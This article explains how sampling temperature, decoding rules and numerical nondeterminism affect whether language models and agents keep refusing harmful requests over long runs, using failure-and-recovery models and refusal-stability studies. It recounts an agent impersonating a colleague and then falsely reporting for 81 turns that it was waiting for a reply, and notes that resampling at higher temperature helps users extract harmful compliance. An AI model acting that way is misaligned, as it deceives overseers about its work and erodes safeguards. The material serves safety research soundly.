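# Does Sampling Randomness Make Aligned Behavior More or Less Reliable over Long Runs?

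## What is sampling randomness, and where does it come from?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one fragment and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, in which the model writes commands, other software carries them out, and the results go back into the text. In most products the decoder picks partly at random, so asking the same question again tends to produce a differently worded answer and occasionally a different decision.

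Aligned behavior is behavior that people intend, such as declining to help with a weapon or leaving a customer's database alone. Developers train models to behave this way, but as long as the decoder picks tokens at random, training can only make bad behavior improbable. A model that declines a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. One run (a complete conversation or agent task) may take hundreds of steps, and the new random draws at each step add more chances for bad behavior. But randomness may also help, because a model that always follows its most probable path may have trouble leaving that path when it is wrong. Weighing these two effects requires knowing where the randomness enters and what the settings that control it do.

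### From scores to a chosen token

The fragments are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it puts the text through a long series of multiplications and additions and arrives at one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function known as softmax converts them into probabilities:

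p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and p_i is its probability. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the values add up to one. T is the temperature, which the operator can set. At T = 1, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. A lower T widens the gaps between the scores and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token. A higher T narrows the gaps and shifts probability toward lower-scoring tokens.

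Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, work this through for a customer-service agent with four possible next moves:

| Next move | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
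| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The ranking stays the same throughout. Denial, however, goes from about one time in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

To pick a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. At T = 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637 and escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalation. The decoder appends the chosen token, and the model computes new scores for the longer text.

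Because of that last step, a single draw affects every later probability. A different draw may change only the phrasing of a chat reply, but when an agent writes a database query, a few tokens can determine whether it covers only active customers or pending ones too. The agent then continues from the results.

Under fixed conditions, the same text yields the same scores. The decoder adds randomness afterward, when it samples each token. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing a network that wanders at random through trains of thought. When a model reasons at length before answering, the decoder samples the reasoning token by token, as it does any other text.

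### The other decoding settings

Temperature is one of several decoding settings, the rules and numbers that turn token probabilities into text. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The formula above approaches the same result as T approaches zero. At T = 0 it would divide by zero, so software usually decodes greedily when the temperature is set to 0.

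Other rules cut the list of candidate tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Because k is fixed, it can be too large or too small for the context. A k of 40 keeps 39 worse tokens when only one is plainly right, and discards most of the suitable tokens when there are hundreds.

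In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced endless repetition when they searched for the most probable passage and gibberish when they sampled from the whole vocabulary. They attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together have substantial probability. As a remedy, they proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set shrinks when the model is more certain and grows when it is less certain.

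Temperature is usually applied before top-p, so it can change which moves top-p keeps. With p = 0.95, the customer-service agent's three most likely moves add up to 98.1% at T = 1, so the decoder drops denial. At T = 2 they add up to only 92.2%, so the decoder keeps denial, with a probability of nearly 8%.

Min-p sampling instead keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, typically 0.05 to 0.1 (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Turning Up the Heat*). In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about rainbows, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which falls to 34.4% at T = 3. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9% and leaves "sunlight" as the only other candidate, at 19.1%. The arithmetic is sound, but *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence for the broader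 claim that min-p improves quality and diversity and found that it did not support the claim.

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, scores and settings, the decoder produces the same text, which helps anyone reconstructing a failure. Fixing the seed doesn't change the probabilities, though. If an operator fixes the seed and sees five safe runs, they have seen the same run five times. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Same Patient, Different Order*, a study of clinical agents.

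In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n complete outputs, a judge scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The judge may be a reward model (a model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer), a classifier, a test or another language model. The method depends on randomness because n greedy outputs would be nearly identical. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes best-of-n as a search for high-scoring outputs that needs no extra training, and warns that a flawed reward model can make the results worse.

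### What temperature does to a refusal

Suppose someone sends a harmful request and the model can begin its reply with only two tokens. Suppose also that at T = 1, the token that opens a refusal has probability 0.99 and the one that opens compliance has 0.01. Under the softmax formula, a temperature of T raises the T = 1 odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T.

At T = 0.5, the 99-to-1 odds in favor of refusing are squared to 9,801 to 1, and the probability of compliance falls to about 0.01%. At T = 1.5, the odds shrink to roughly 21 to 1, and the probability of compliance rises to about 4.5%. On these numbers, lowering the temperature looks like good advice.

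Now suppose that training didn't cover this request, or that the conversation has pushed the model toward complying, so the harmful option has probability 0.60. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of harm. Setting T = 0.5 squares them to 2.25 to 1, which raises the probability of the harmful option to about 69%, and greedy decoding makes it certain. A higher temperature now helps a little, since T = 1.5 lowers the probability to about 57%.

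| Harmful option at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| 60% | always | 69% | 57% |

Low temperature makes the most likely option even more likely, whether or not it is safe. The harm in the top row is a harmful excursion, which occurs because sampling picked an improbable continuation. The harm in the bottom row is a systematic failure, which recurs in most samples of the same task. A setting that suppresses harmful excursions can make systematic failures more frequent. Truncation also fails to prevent systematic failures, since top-p at 0.95 would remove the 1% option but keep the 60% option.

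With more than two options, lowering the temperature can make a harmful reply more likely even when it isn't the most likely one. Suppose a safe reply has probability 0.40, a harmful one has 0.35, and 25 odd but harmless replies have 0.01 each. Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales them to sum to 1, which leaves the odd replies with almost nothing. The safe reply rises to 0.56, but the harmful one also rises, to 0.43. The harmful reply's probability falls toward zero only at still lower temperatures.

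Real refusals also span many tokens, and the decoder applies the temperature to each token separately, so the probability of a whole reply may not follow the formula. A model can start to comply and then refuse two sentences later, or the reverse. The example shows the direction of the effect at a single choice, but experiments are needed to measure how much harm results over a whole reply.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

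Commercial services often return different text for the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so each addition may round, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions per token, and changing their order shifts the scores slightly.

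*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a popular explanation for why the order changes is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the order changes because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, work on many threads at once, and the threads finish in no fixed sequence. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of this explanation. The post points out that the same multiplication on the same GPU gives bit-for-bit the same result a thousand times in a row.

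In He's account, the cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing. The server's load is unrelated to any one user's prompt, so the variation looks random to that user. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this account fairly well. They varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, any of which can change the order of operations without threads racing each other.

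Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the better version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

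Rounding matters mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in the probabilities themselves and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. It also found that the noise affects text at temperatures above zero. Rounding error is therefore unlikely to change a refusal that has a 99% probability. It can affect an evenly balanced decision, as well as the many near-ties that come before any decision in a long text.

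Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, are affected the most. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, using greedy decoding under twelve hardware and batch configurations. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The variation on that test disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

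Numerical nondeterminism refers to differences between outputs at identical settings that come from hardware arithmetic and request batching. It also affects safety decisions. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that at temperature 0, between 5 and 12% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, got a different safety label on at least one of five repeats, though some of this variation came from inconsistency in the judge that assigned the labels.

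Someone who controls the machine can avoid most of this randomness. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing agent failures by re-running them, a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. The paper also notes that some leading models may no longer accept a temperature setting. On their own hardware, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that greedy decoding repeated perfectly while the server was otherwise idle, but 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text when the server had other traffic.

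An agent's runs also diverge for reasons outside the model, such as a web page changing between runs or a tool timing out. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this.

### Sameness and reliability

Whether such variation matters depends on what has to stay the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that outputs are identical. Distributional reproducibility means that individual outputs differ but their frequencies hold steady, so a model that refuses 97% of the time this week also does so next week. Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning or decision does not. The paper argues strongly against treating identical outputs as the goal, but readers can use its terms without accepting that argument.

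The Feynman answers fail the first test but pass the third at the point where they split, because Queens is in New York City. An agent's runs should be compared by the actions it takes. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave small open models tasks in a simulated medical-records system and ran each task five times. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, 43 tasks had at least one run in which the agent placed an order. In 22 of those tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same failing verdict even though the orders differed materially. Small differences in a command could also determine whether the server accepted it. When the researchers sent one identical order to two addresses that the agents had used interchangeably, the record server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other.

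A safety tester probably needs the middle kind of reproducibility most, because a harm rate measured in testing predicts the rate in deployment only if the distribution stays the same. But a model can be perfectly reproducible in this sense and still behave badly, for example by complying with 1% of dangerous requests month after month.

"Reliable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a low average rate of harm, a low chance of the worst outcome, or the same decision every time. Researchers often measure this last kind of reliability by the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the safety decision changes between repeated samples. Much of the disagreement about temperature comes from switching between these meanings.

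*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. In the refusal example, if a refusal counts as success, the model that refuses 99% of the time scores 0.96. The model that complies 60% of the time at T = 1 scores 0.04 there and 0.15 at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding it does harm every time and scores a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of whether the agent is right, so showing that a lower temperature makes a model more consistent does not show that it makes the model safer.

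Averages can also hide how severe the failures are. For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, on a scale where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that commits grave violations in 1%. Few operators would consider the two equivalent, especially if the grave violation is an irreversible action such as a payment or a deletion. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. They take this idea from older engineering fields such as aviation,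 where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

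## How do small chances of failure and recovery add up over a long run?

In the refusal example, the model complied with a harmful request 1% of the time at T = 1. Suppose an agent meets a hundred such requests in one run and its responses are sampled independently. The probability that it refuses them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it complies at least once in 63% of runs. At T = 0.5 it complies at least once in about 1% of runs, and at T = 1.5 in 99%.

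In general, if each step fails with probability e and no step affects any other, a run of N steps stays clean with probability

(1 − e)^N

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a baseline. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will more likely than not fail at least once in a run of 69 or more steps. For small e the formula is close to exp(−eN), so the result depends almost entirely on eN, the expected number of failures. A thousand steps at one failure in a thousand carry about the same 63% chance of at least one failure as a hundred steps at one in a hundred. For 99% of thousand-step runs to have no failures, the failure rate must be about one in 100,000 steps.

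For safety, N should count only the steps at which harm is possible. If an agent spends 950 steps reading files and 50 at points where it could leak one, N is 50. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) calls these points safety-critical opportunities, and its argument doesn't require the steps to be independent. If the chance of a violation at every opportunity is at least some fixed ε > 0, whatever happened earlier in the run, the probability of getting through N opportunities safely is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. Sampling from the whole vocabulary probably guarantees such an ε, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but ε may be far too small to matter in any real run.

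### Ord's half-life model

The best-known application of this arithmetic to AI agents concerns unfinished tasks rather than harm. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed people on software and research tasks and recorded how often AI agents completed the same ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for their results: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task.

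In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, the chance of failing in the next moment is called the hazard. If an agent's hazard is constant, its success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does over time. The agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under Ord's formula, an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks that are ln(p)/ln(0.5) half-lives long, which is about a third of a half-life for 80% success and a seventieth for 99%. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person at most about 51 seconds.

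A constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of time, arises under the fairly strong assumptions that a task splits into subtasks, that all of them must succeed, and that each has an independent chance of failure that depends only on its length. Ord took the constant-hazard model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents work this way and that they are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

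A constant hazard rate fit the data only loosely, though. It implies that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, but Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of the METR data fitted a falling hazard rate to every model.

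Even that conclusion may not hold, because mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half have a 1% chance. In the first minute, the average chance is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, and the average chance for the remaining runs is 1.5%, although no task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and finds no evidence that the hazard falls in repeated runs of the same tasks.

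Ord's half-life measures task failure, not harm. An agent can fail to finish a task without hurting anyone, or finish it after leaking a file. The structure of the argument still carries over to safety, particularly its assumption that an agent that goes wrong stays wrong.

### Adding recovery

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The formula (1 − e)^N counts this run as one failure, and would do the same if the agent had noticed the mistake one turn later.

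A two-state model can represent the difference between these runs. At each step the agent is in either a good state or a bad state. It moves from good to bad with probability a and from bad to good with probability b. These probabilities depend only on the current state, which makes the model a Markov chain. Telecommunications engineers use the same idea to describe bursts of errors on a noisy line.

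Let x be the probability that the agent is in the bad state now. It can be there at the next step in two ways. Either it is there already and doesn't leave, with probability x(1 − b), or it is in the good state and enters, with probability (1 − x)a. Adding these gives

next x = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a = a + (1 − a − b)x

Over a long run, x settles at the value that no longer changes from one step to the next. Setting next x equal to x gives (a + b)x = a, and therefore

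x = a/(a + b)

The starting point stops mattering because each step multiplies the distance from a/(a + b) by 1 − a − b. In the university notes *CS 547 Lecture 34*, Myers reaches the same limit by multiplying the table of transition probabilities by itself until it stops changing. A good spell lasts 1/a steps on average and a bad spell lasts 1/b, so bad spells take up a/(a + b) of all steps in the long run.

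Take an invented example in which a higher temperature triples the chance of entering the bad state and multiplies the chance of leaving it by ten:

| Invented example | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step of entering the bad state (a) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Chance per step of leaving it (b) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Average length of a bad spell | 50 steps | 5 steps |
| Long-run share of time in the bad state | 4.8% | 1.5% |
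| Expected entries in 1,000 steps | about 1 | about 3 |
| Chance of at least one entry in 1,000 steps | 63% | 95% |

If the agent starts in the good state, it spends about 45 of its first 1,000 steps in the bad state at the low temperature and about 15 at the higher one. An operator whose agent wastes money while it is stuck in a loop would prefer the higher temperature. If the bad state instead begins with a payment to the wrong account, the harm is complete on entry, so leaving quickly helps little and the low temperature is better.

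### The break-even condition

The share of time in the bad state, a/(a + b), equals 1/(1 + b/a), so it depends only on the ratio of b to a. Randomness reduces that share only if it multiplies b by more than it multiplies a. In the example, the higher temperature triples a, so it reduces the share only if it also raises b above 0.06. At exactly 0.06, the agent would spend the same 4.8% of its time in the bad state, but in three times as many spells, each a third as long.

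Because b is a probability, it can't exceed 1. If an agent at low temperature already leaves the bad state half the time, randomness can at most double b, which can't make up for a tripling of a. So randomness can help most when an agent gets badly stuck. Under greedy decoding, an agent may enter a loop it never leaves, so b is zero and the long-run share of time in the bad state is 100%. Any b above zero eventually lowers that share, although a b of one in a million would make almost no difference in a thousand steps.

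Experiments are needed to measure how much temperature raises b. An error message, an automatic test or a person reading the log may also raise b by alerting the agent to a mistake, without making new mistakes more likely. An operator who can add such a check should compare randomness with that option as well as with doing nothing.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Recovery means that the agent behaves acceptably again, which is different from repairing the damage. If the agent in the simulated company had realized its mistake and written to the right person, the account would still have had the wrong name. Somebody could have changed the name back, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read.

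*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for fully reversing an action: there must be a complete record of the earlier state, the actor must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Some actions that fail this test still allow compensation, which leaves a limited difference that the actor accepts. The rest are irreversible. The same command can belong in different classes at different times. In one of the paper's tests, deleting a table that an agent had added to a database undid the agent's work but also erased a row that someone else had since put in it.

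Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify about a million actions by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, a run of a thousand actions would include about eight. The rate must vary a lot by job, since an agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action with every reply.

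To include irreversible harm in the two-state model, let each step in the bad state carry a probability c of causing it. A visit to the bad state now ends in one of two ways, and harm comes before recovery with probability c/(b + c). The average wait for irreversible harm follows in three steps:

1. The agent spends 1/a steps in the good state before each visit, and the visit lasts 1/(b + c) steps.
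2. It takes (b + c)/c visits, on average, for one to end in harm.
3. Multiplying the number of visits by the length of each cycle gives (a + b + c)/(ac) steps.

Randomness lengthens this wait only if it multiplies b + c by more than it multiplies a, assuming that it leaves c alone. When c is much smaller than b, this is nearly the same condition as before. When c is much larger than b, even a big improvement in b barely changes the sum, and almost any increase in a brings the harm sooner. In the invented example, the two temperatures break even at c = 0.07:

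| Chance of irreversible harm per step in the bad state | Harm within 1,000 steps, low temperature | Harm within 1,000 steps, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 27% | 13% |
| 7% | 54% | 54% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| Certain on entry | 63% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues use a model of the same form, also with illustrative numbers, to show how much recovery can matter. In their model, a run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and an error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps with no recovery, compared with about 60% when there is a 25% chance of recovery per step.

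Measurements of c are scarce, but it probably varies widely between kinds of work. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent 357 times on simulated office and technical tasks and fitted a Markov chain in which a violation is a state the agent cannot leave. In research and communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any state. If the risk is the same at each step, these figures work out to roughly 32% and 1% per step, compared with 7% in the invented example.

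The comparison is rough because Dhodapkar and Pishori's classifier used only the agent's choice of tools, not what it wrote, so it could count a harmless email as a leak. Their conclusion that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from the design of their chain, which has no state for a task that ends safely.

When c is high, an operator gains more from keeping the agent out of the bad state, or from removing its ability to act irreversibly, than from helping it recover. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different model, where neither reviewing an agent's actions nor undoing their effects can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

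### What the two-state model leaves out

A Markov chain's next state depends only on its current one, whereas a language model computes each token from all the text in its context. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which models written reasoning as a Markov chain, acknowledges this difference. One test of the Markov assumption is whether earlier states help predict the next one, and Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, include this test in their method for fitting chains to agents' logs. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the current state alone predicted the next one 75% of the time, and adding the two states before it raised that to 84%. However, their alarm for coming violations worked no better with one extra state of memory.

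Errors may also be correlated. If every thousand-step run has a failure chance of one in a thousand per step, 63% of runs contain a failure. Suppose instead that one run in ten has a 1% chance per step and the other nine have none. The average is still one failure per run, but only about 10% of runs contain any, and those contain about ten each. Clustering by itself therefore makes a run less likely to contain a failure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially more likely to fail, which can happen when early mistakes cause later ones and so raise the total. Correlation also matters for temperature, since an agent that goes wrong because of a misleading instruction may go wrong again on the next draw.

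Bad states also come in many kinds, and a rare kind can account for most of the time spent in bad states if it is hard to leave. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates malformed commands, which the software rejects at once, from valid commands that do the wrong thing without an error message, and gives them different recovery rates. In the higher-temperature column of the invented example, suppose nine in ten entries into a bad state lead to a loop that the agent leaves with probability 0.2, and the tenth leads to a false belief that it drops with probability 0.001. The share of time in some bad state rises from 1.5% to 24%, and the false belief accounts for 96% of that time. A temperature that helps agents leave loops would then do well in an experiment on loops but improve the whole run very little.

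Finally, the recovery chance b may shrink the longer a bad state lasts, because each wrong step adds text that supports the next one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in 69.5% of runs, the agent never recovered from its first mistake to solve the task, though some of those tasks may have been too hard. With a constant b, every bad state ends eventually. If b starts at 0.2 and halves with each further step, about 65% of bad states never end, and in a long enough run the agent is sure to enter one of them. An experiment that measured recovery only in the first few steps after a mistake would miss the later decline in b and overstate how useful randomness is.

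## Does a higher temperature make models break safety rules more often?

In the two-state model, the case against randomness depends on *a*, the chance per step of entering a bad state. The closest evidence on how temperature changes *a* comes from experiments on single requests, in which researchers send a model the same harmful request several times at several temperatures and count how often it complies. In most of these experiments, a higher temperature makes the model's decisions less consistent. It has a smaller effect on the average amount of harm, and up to T = 1 it sometimes reduces harm.

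Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone weakened the refusals of early open models, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts from that result. Later experiments have repeated each request more often, so researchers can measure average compliance and consistency separately.

### Decisions become less consistent

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The requests were plain ones, without wording designed to get around a refusal. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, sampling from the whole vocabulary, and a judge model labeled every answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. The flip rate here is the share of requests that got more than one label in five answers:

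| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

Llama's flip rate keeps rising as temperature increases, but nearly all of Qwen 3's increase comes between 0 and 0.3, so lowering Qwen 3's temperature from 1 to 0.3 would make it barely more consistent.

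Larsen also gives each request a safety stability index, the share of answers to it that have the most common label. If a model refuses a request in 17 of 20 answers, the request scores 0.85. Like Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, the index doesn't measure whether the usual decision is safe. The average index across requests and models fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1.

That change is small. Larsen measures effect size with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every request ranks the four temperatures in the same order of stability and 0 if there is no agreement. Larsen's value is 0.038. Between 72 and 82% of requests, depending on the model, got the same label in all 20 answers, so they were equally stable at every temperature. The large number of requests makes the effect statistically clear, but it comes from the minority whose labels varied.

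A larger experiment found more extreme instability in some models. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at six temperatures between 0 and 1. They also ran the models at three levels of numerical precision, because operators often round a model's parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. A panel of six judge models labeled the responses.

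Prasad and Pal measure average harm by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response. They measure instability by DFR, which is presumably a decision flip rate much like Larsen's. In vulnerable models, DFR reached 53.0% at T = 1, even when average attack success changed only modestly. Rounding to 4 bits left attack success the same or lower in seven of the nine models, but it rose from 18.5% to 36.0% in the weakest, SmolLM3-3B. The combined effect of rounding and a higher temperature was mostly no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

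### Why average harm can stay flat

In Larsen's data, average compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, although three of the four models flipped most often at that temperature. Both can be true because, as in the refusal example, a higher temperature makes compliance more likely where the model usually refuses and less likely where it usually complies.

Suppose that under greedy decoding a model always complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 95. Its compliance rate is 5%, and no request gets both compliance and refusal. At T = 1, the model always refuses 80 of the requests and has a 20% chance of complying with each of the other 20. Its compliance rate falls to 4%, but about 13 of the 100 requests will get both compliance and refusal in a test with five samples per request.

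Temperature has a similar effect on ordinary exam questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters answered each multiple-choice question ten times. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered its average accuracy only from 48.5% to 46.5%, but the share of questions it answered the same way every time fell from 74% to 34%. The share it always got right fell from 41% to 24%, and the share it always got wrong fell from 33% to 10%. A student who can ask ten times and check the answers is therefore better off at the higher temperature, because the model gets at least one answer right on 90% of the questions instead of 67%. In the same way, a higher temperature helps someone who keeps repeating a harmful request until the model complies.

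In some models, average harm rises with temperature. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of two small open models on ordinary questions and answers, which by itself weakens refusals, and then gave them 440 unsafe instructions. The Llama versions always complied more on average at T = 0.7 than at T = 0. Temperature made no discernible difference for the Mistral versions.

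The extra training mattered much more than temperature did, and chance differences between training runs sometimes did too. In the most extreme case, Llama models that Fraser and colleagues trained on the same data with different random seeds complied with 73% to 82% of the instructions. The results at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one version might have concluded that temperature had no effect or the opposite effect.

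### Borderline requests and wavering judges

Much of the flipping happens where it is unclear what the model should do. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and called a request unstable if its stability fell below 0.8. The 112 requests about copyrighted material had a mean stability of 0.568 and a compliance rate of 45.9%, and 89% of them were unstable. The 118 requests about hacking had a mean stability of 0.862, and 22% were unstable. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Inconsistency about reciting copyrighted passages is a problem, but the hacking figure is more troubling because it is closer to what most people worry about when they hear that a model's refusals are unreliable.

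Some flips are also only between refusing and partially answering. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests got more than one label across all temperatures and seeds. If partial answers count as refusals, the figure falls to 11.4%.

Other flips come from the judge, which itself ran at a temperature of 1. To find them, Larsen looked at requests whose five greedy answers were identical, so only the judge could have caused a flip. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 were judge errors. If the judge gave mixed labels at the same rate across all of Qwen 2.5's answers, it would account for about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama attributes about 1 of its 45 flips to the judge. The rise in Llama's flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6% therefore looks mostly real, but more than half of Qwen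 2.5's starting rate of 9.2% may be noise from the judge.

A second judge also labeled the answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5. When Larsen counted only the answers both judges agreed on, the flip rate across all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This probably removes some real flips too, because judges disagree most about ambiguous answers.

Rounding a model's parameters can change labels too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with copies rounded to 8 bits, which barely changes their probabilities, and used greedy decoding throughout. Regenerating answers from the same unrounded model gave identical text. In a stress test that put many answers close to the line between refusing and complying, rounding changed the judged label on 3 to 10% of requests, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful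 answers changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. A flip rate therefore mostly reflects how many requests lie near that line, and gives little indication of whether a setting pushes models towards refusing or complying.

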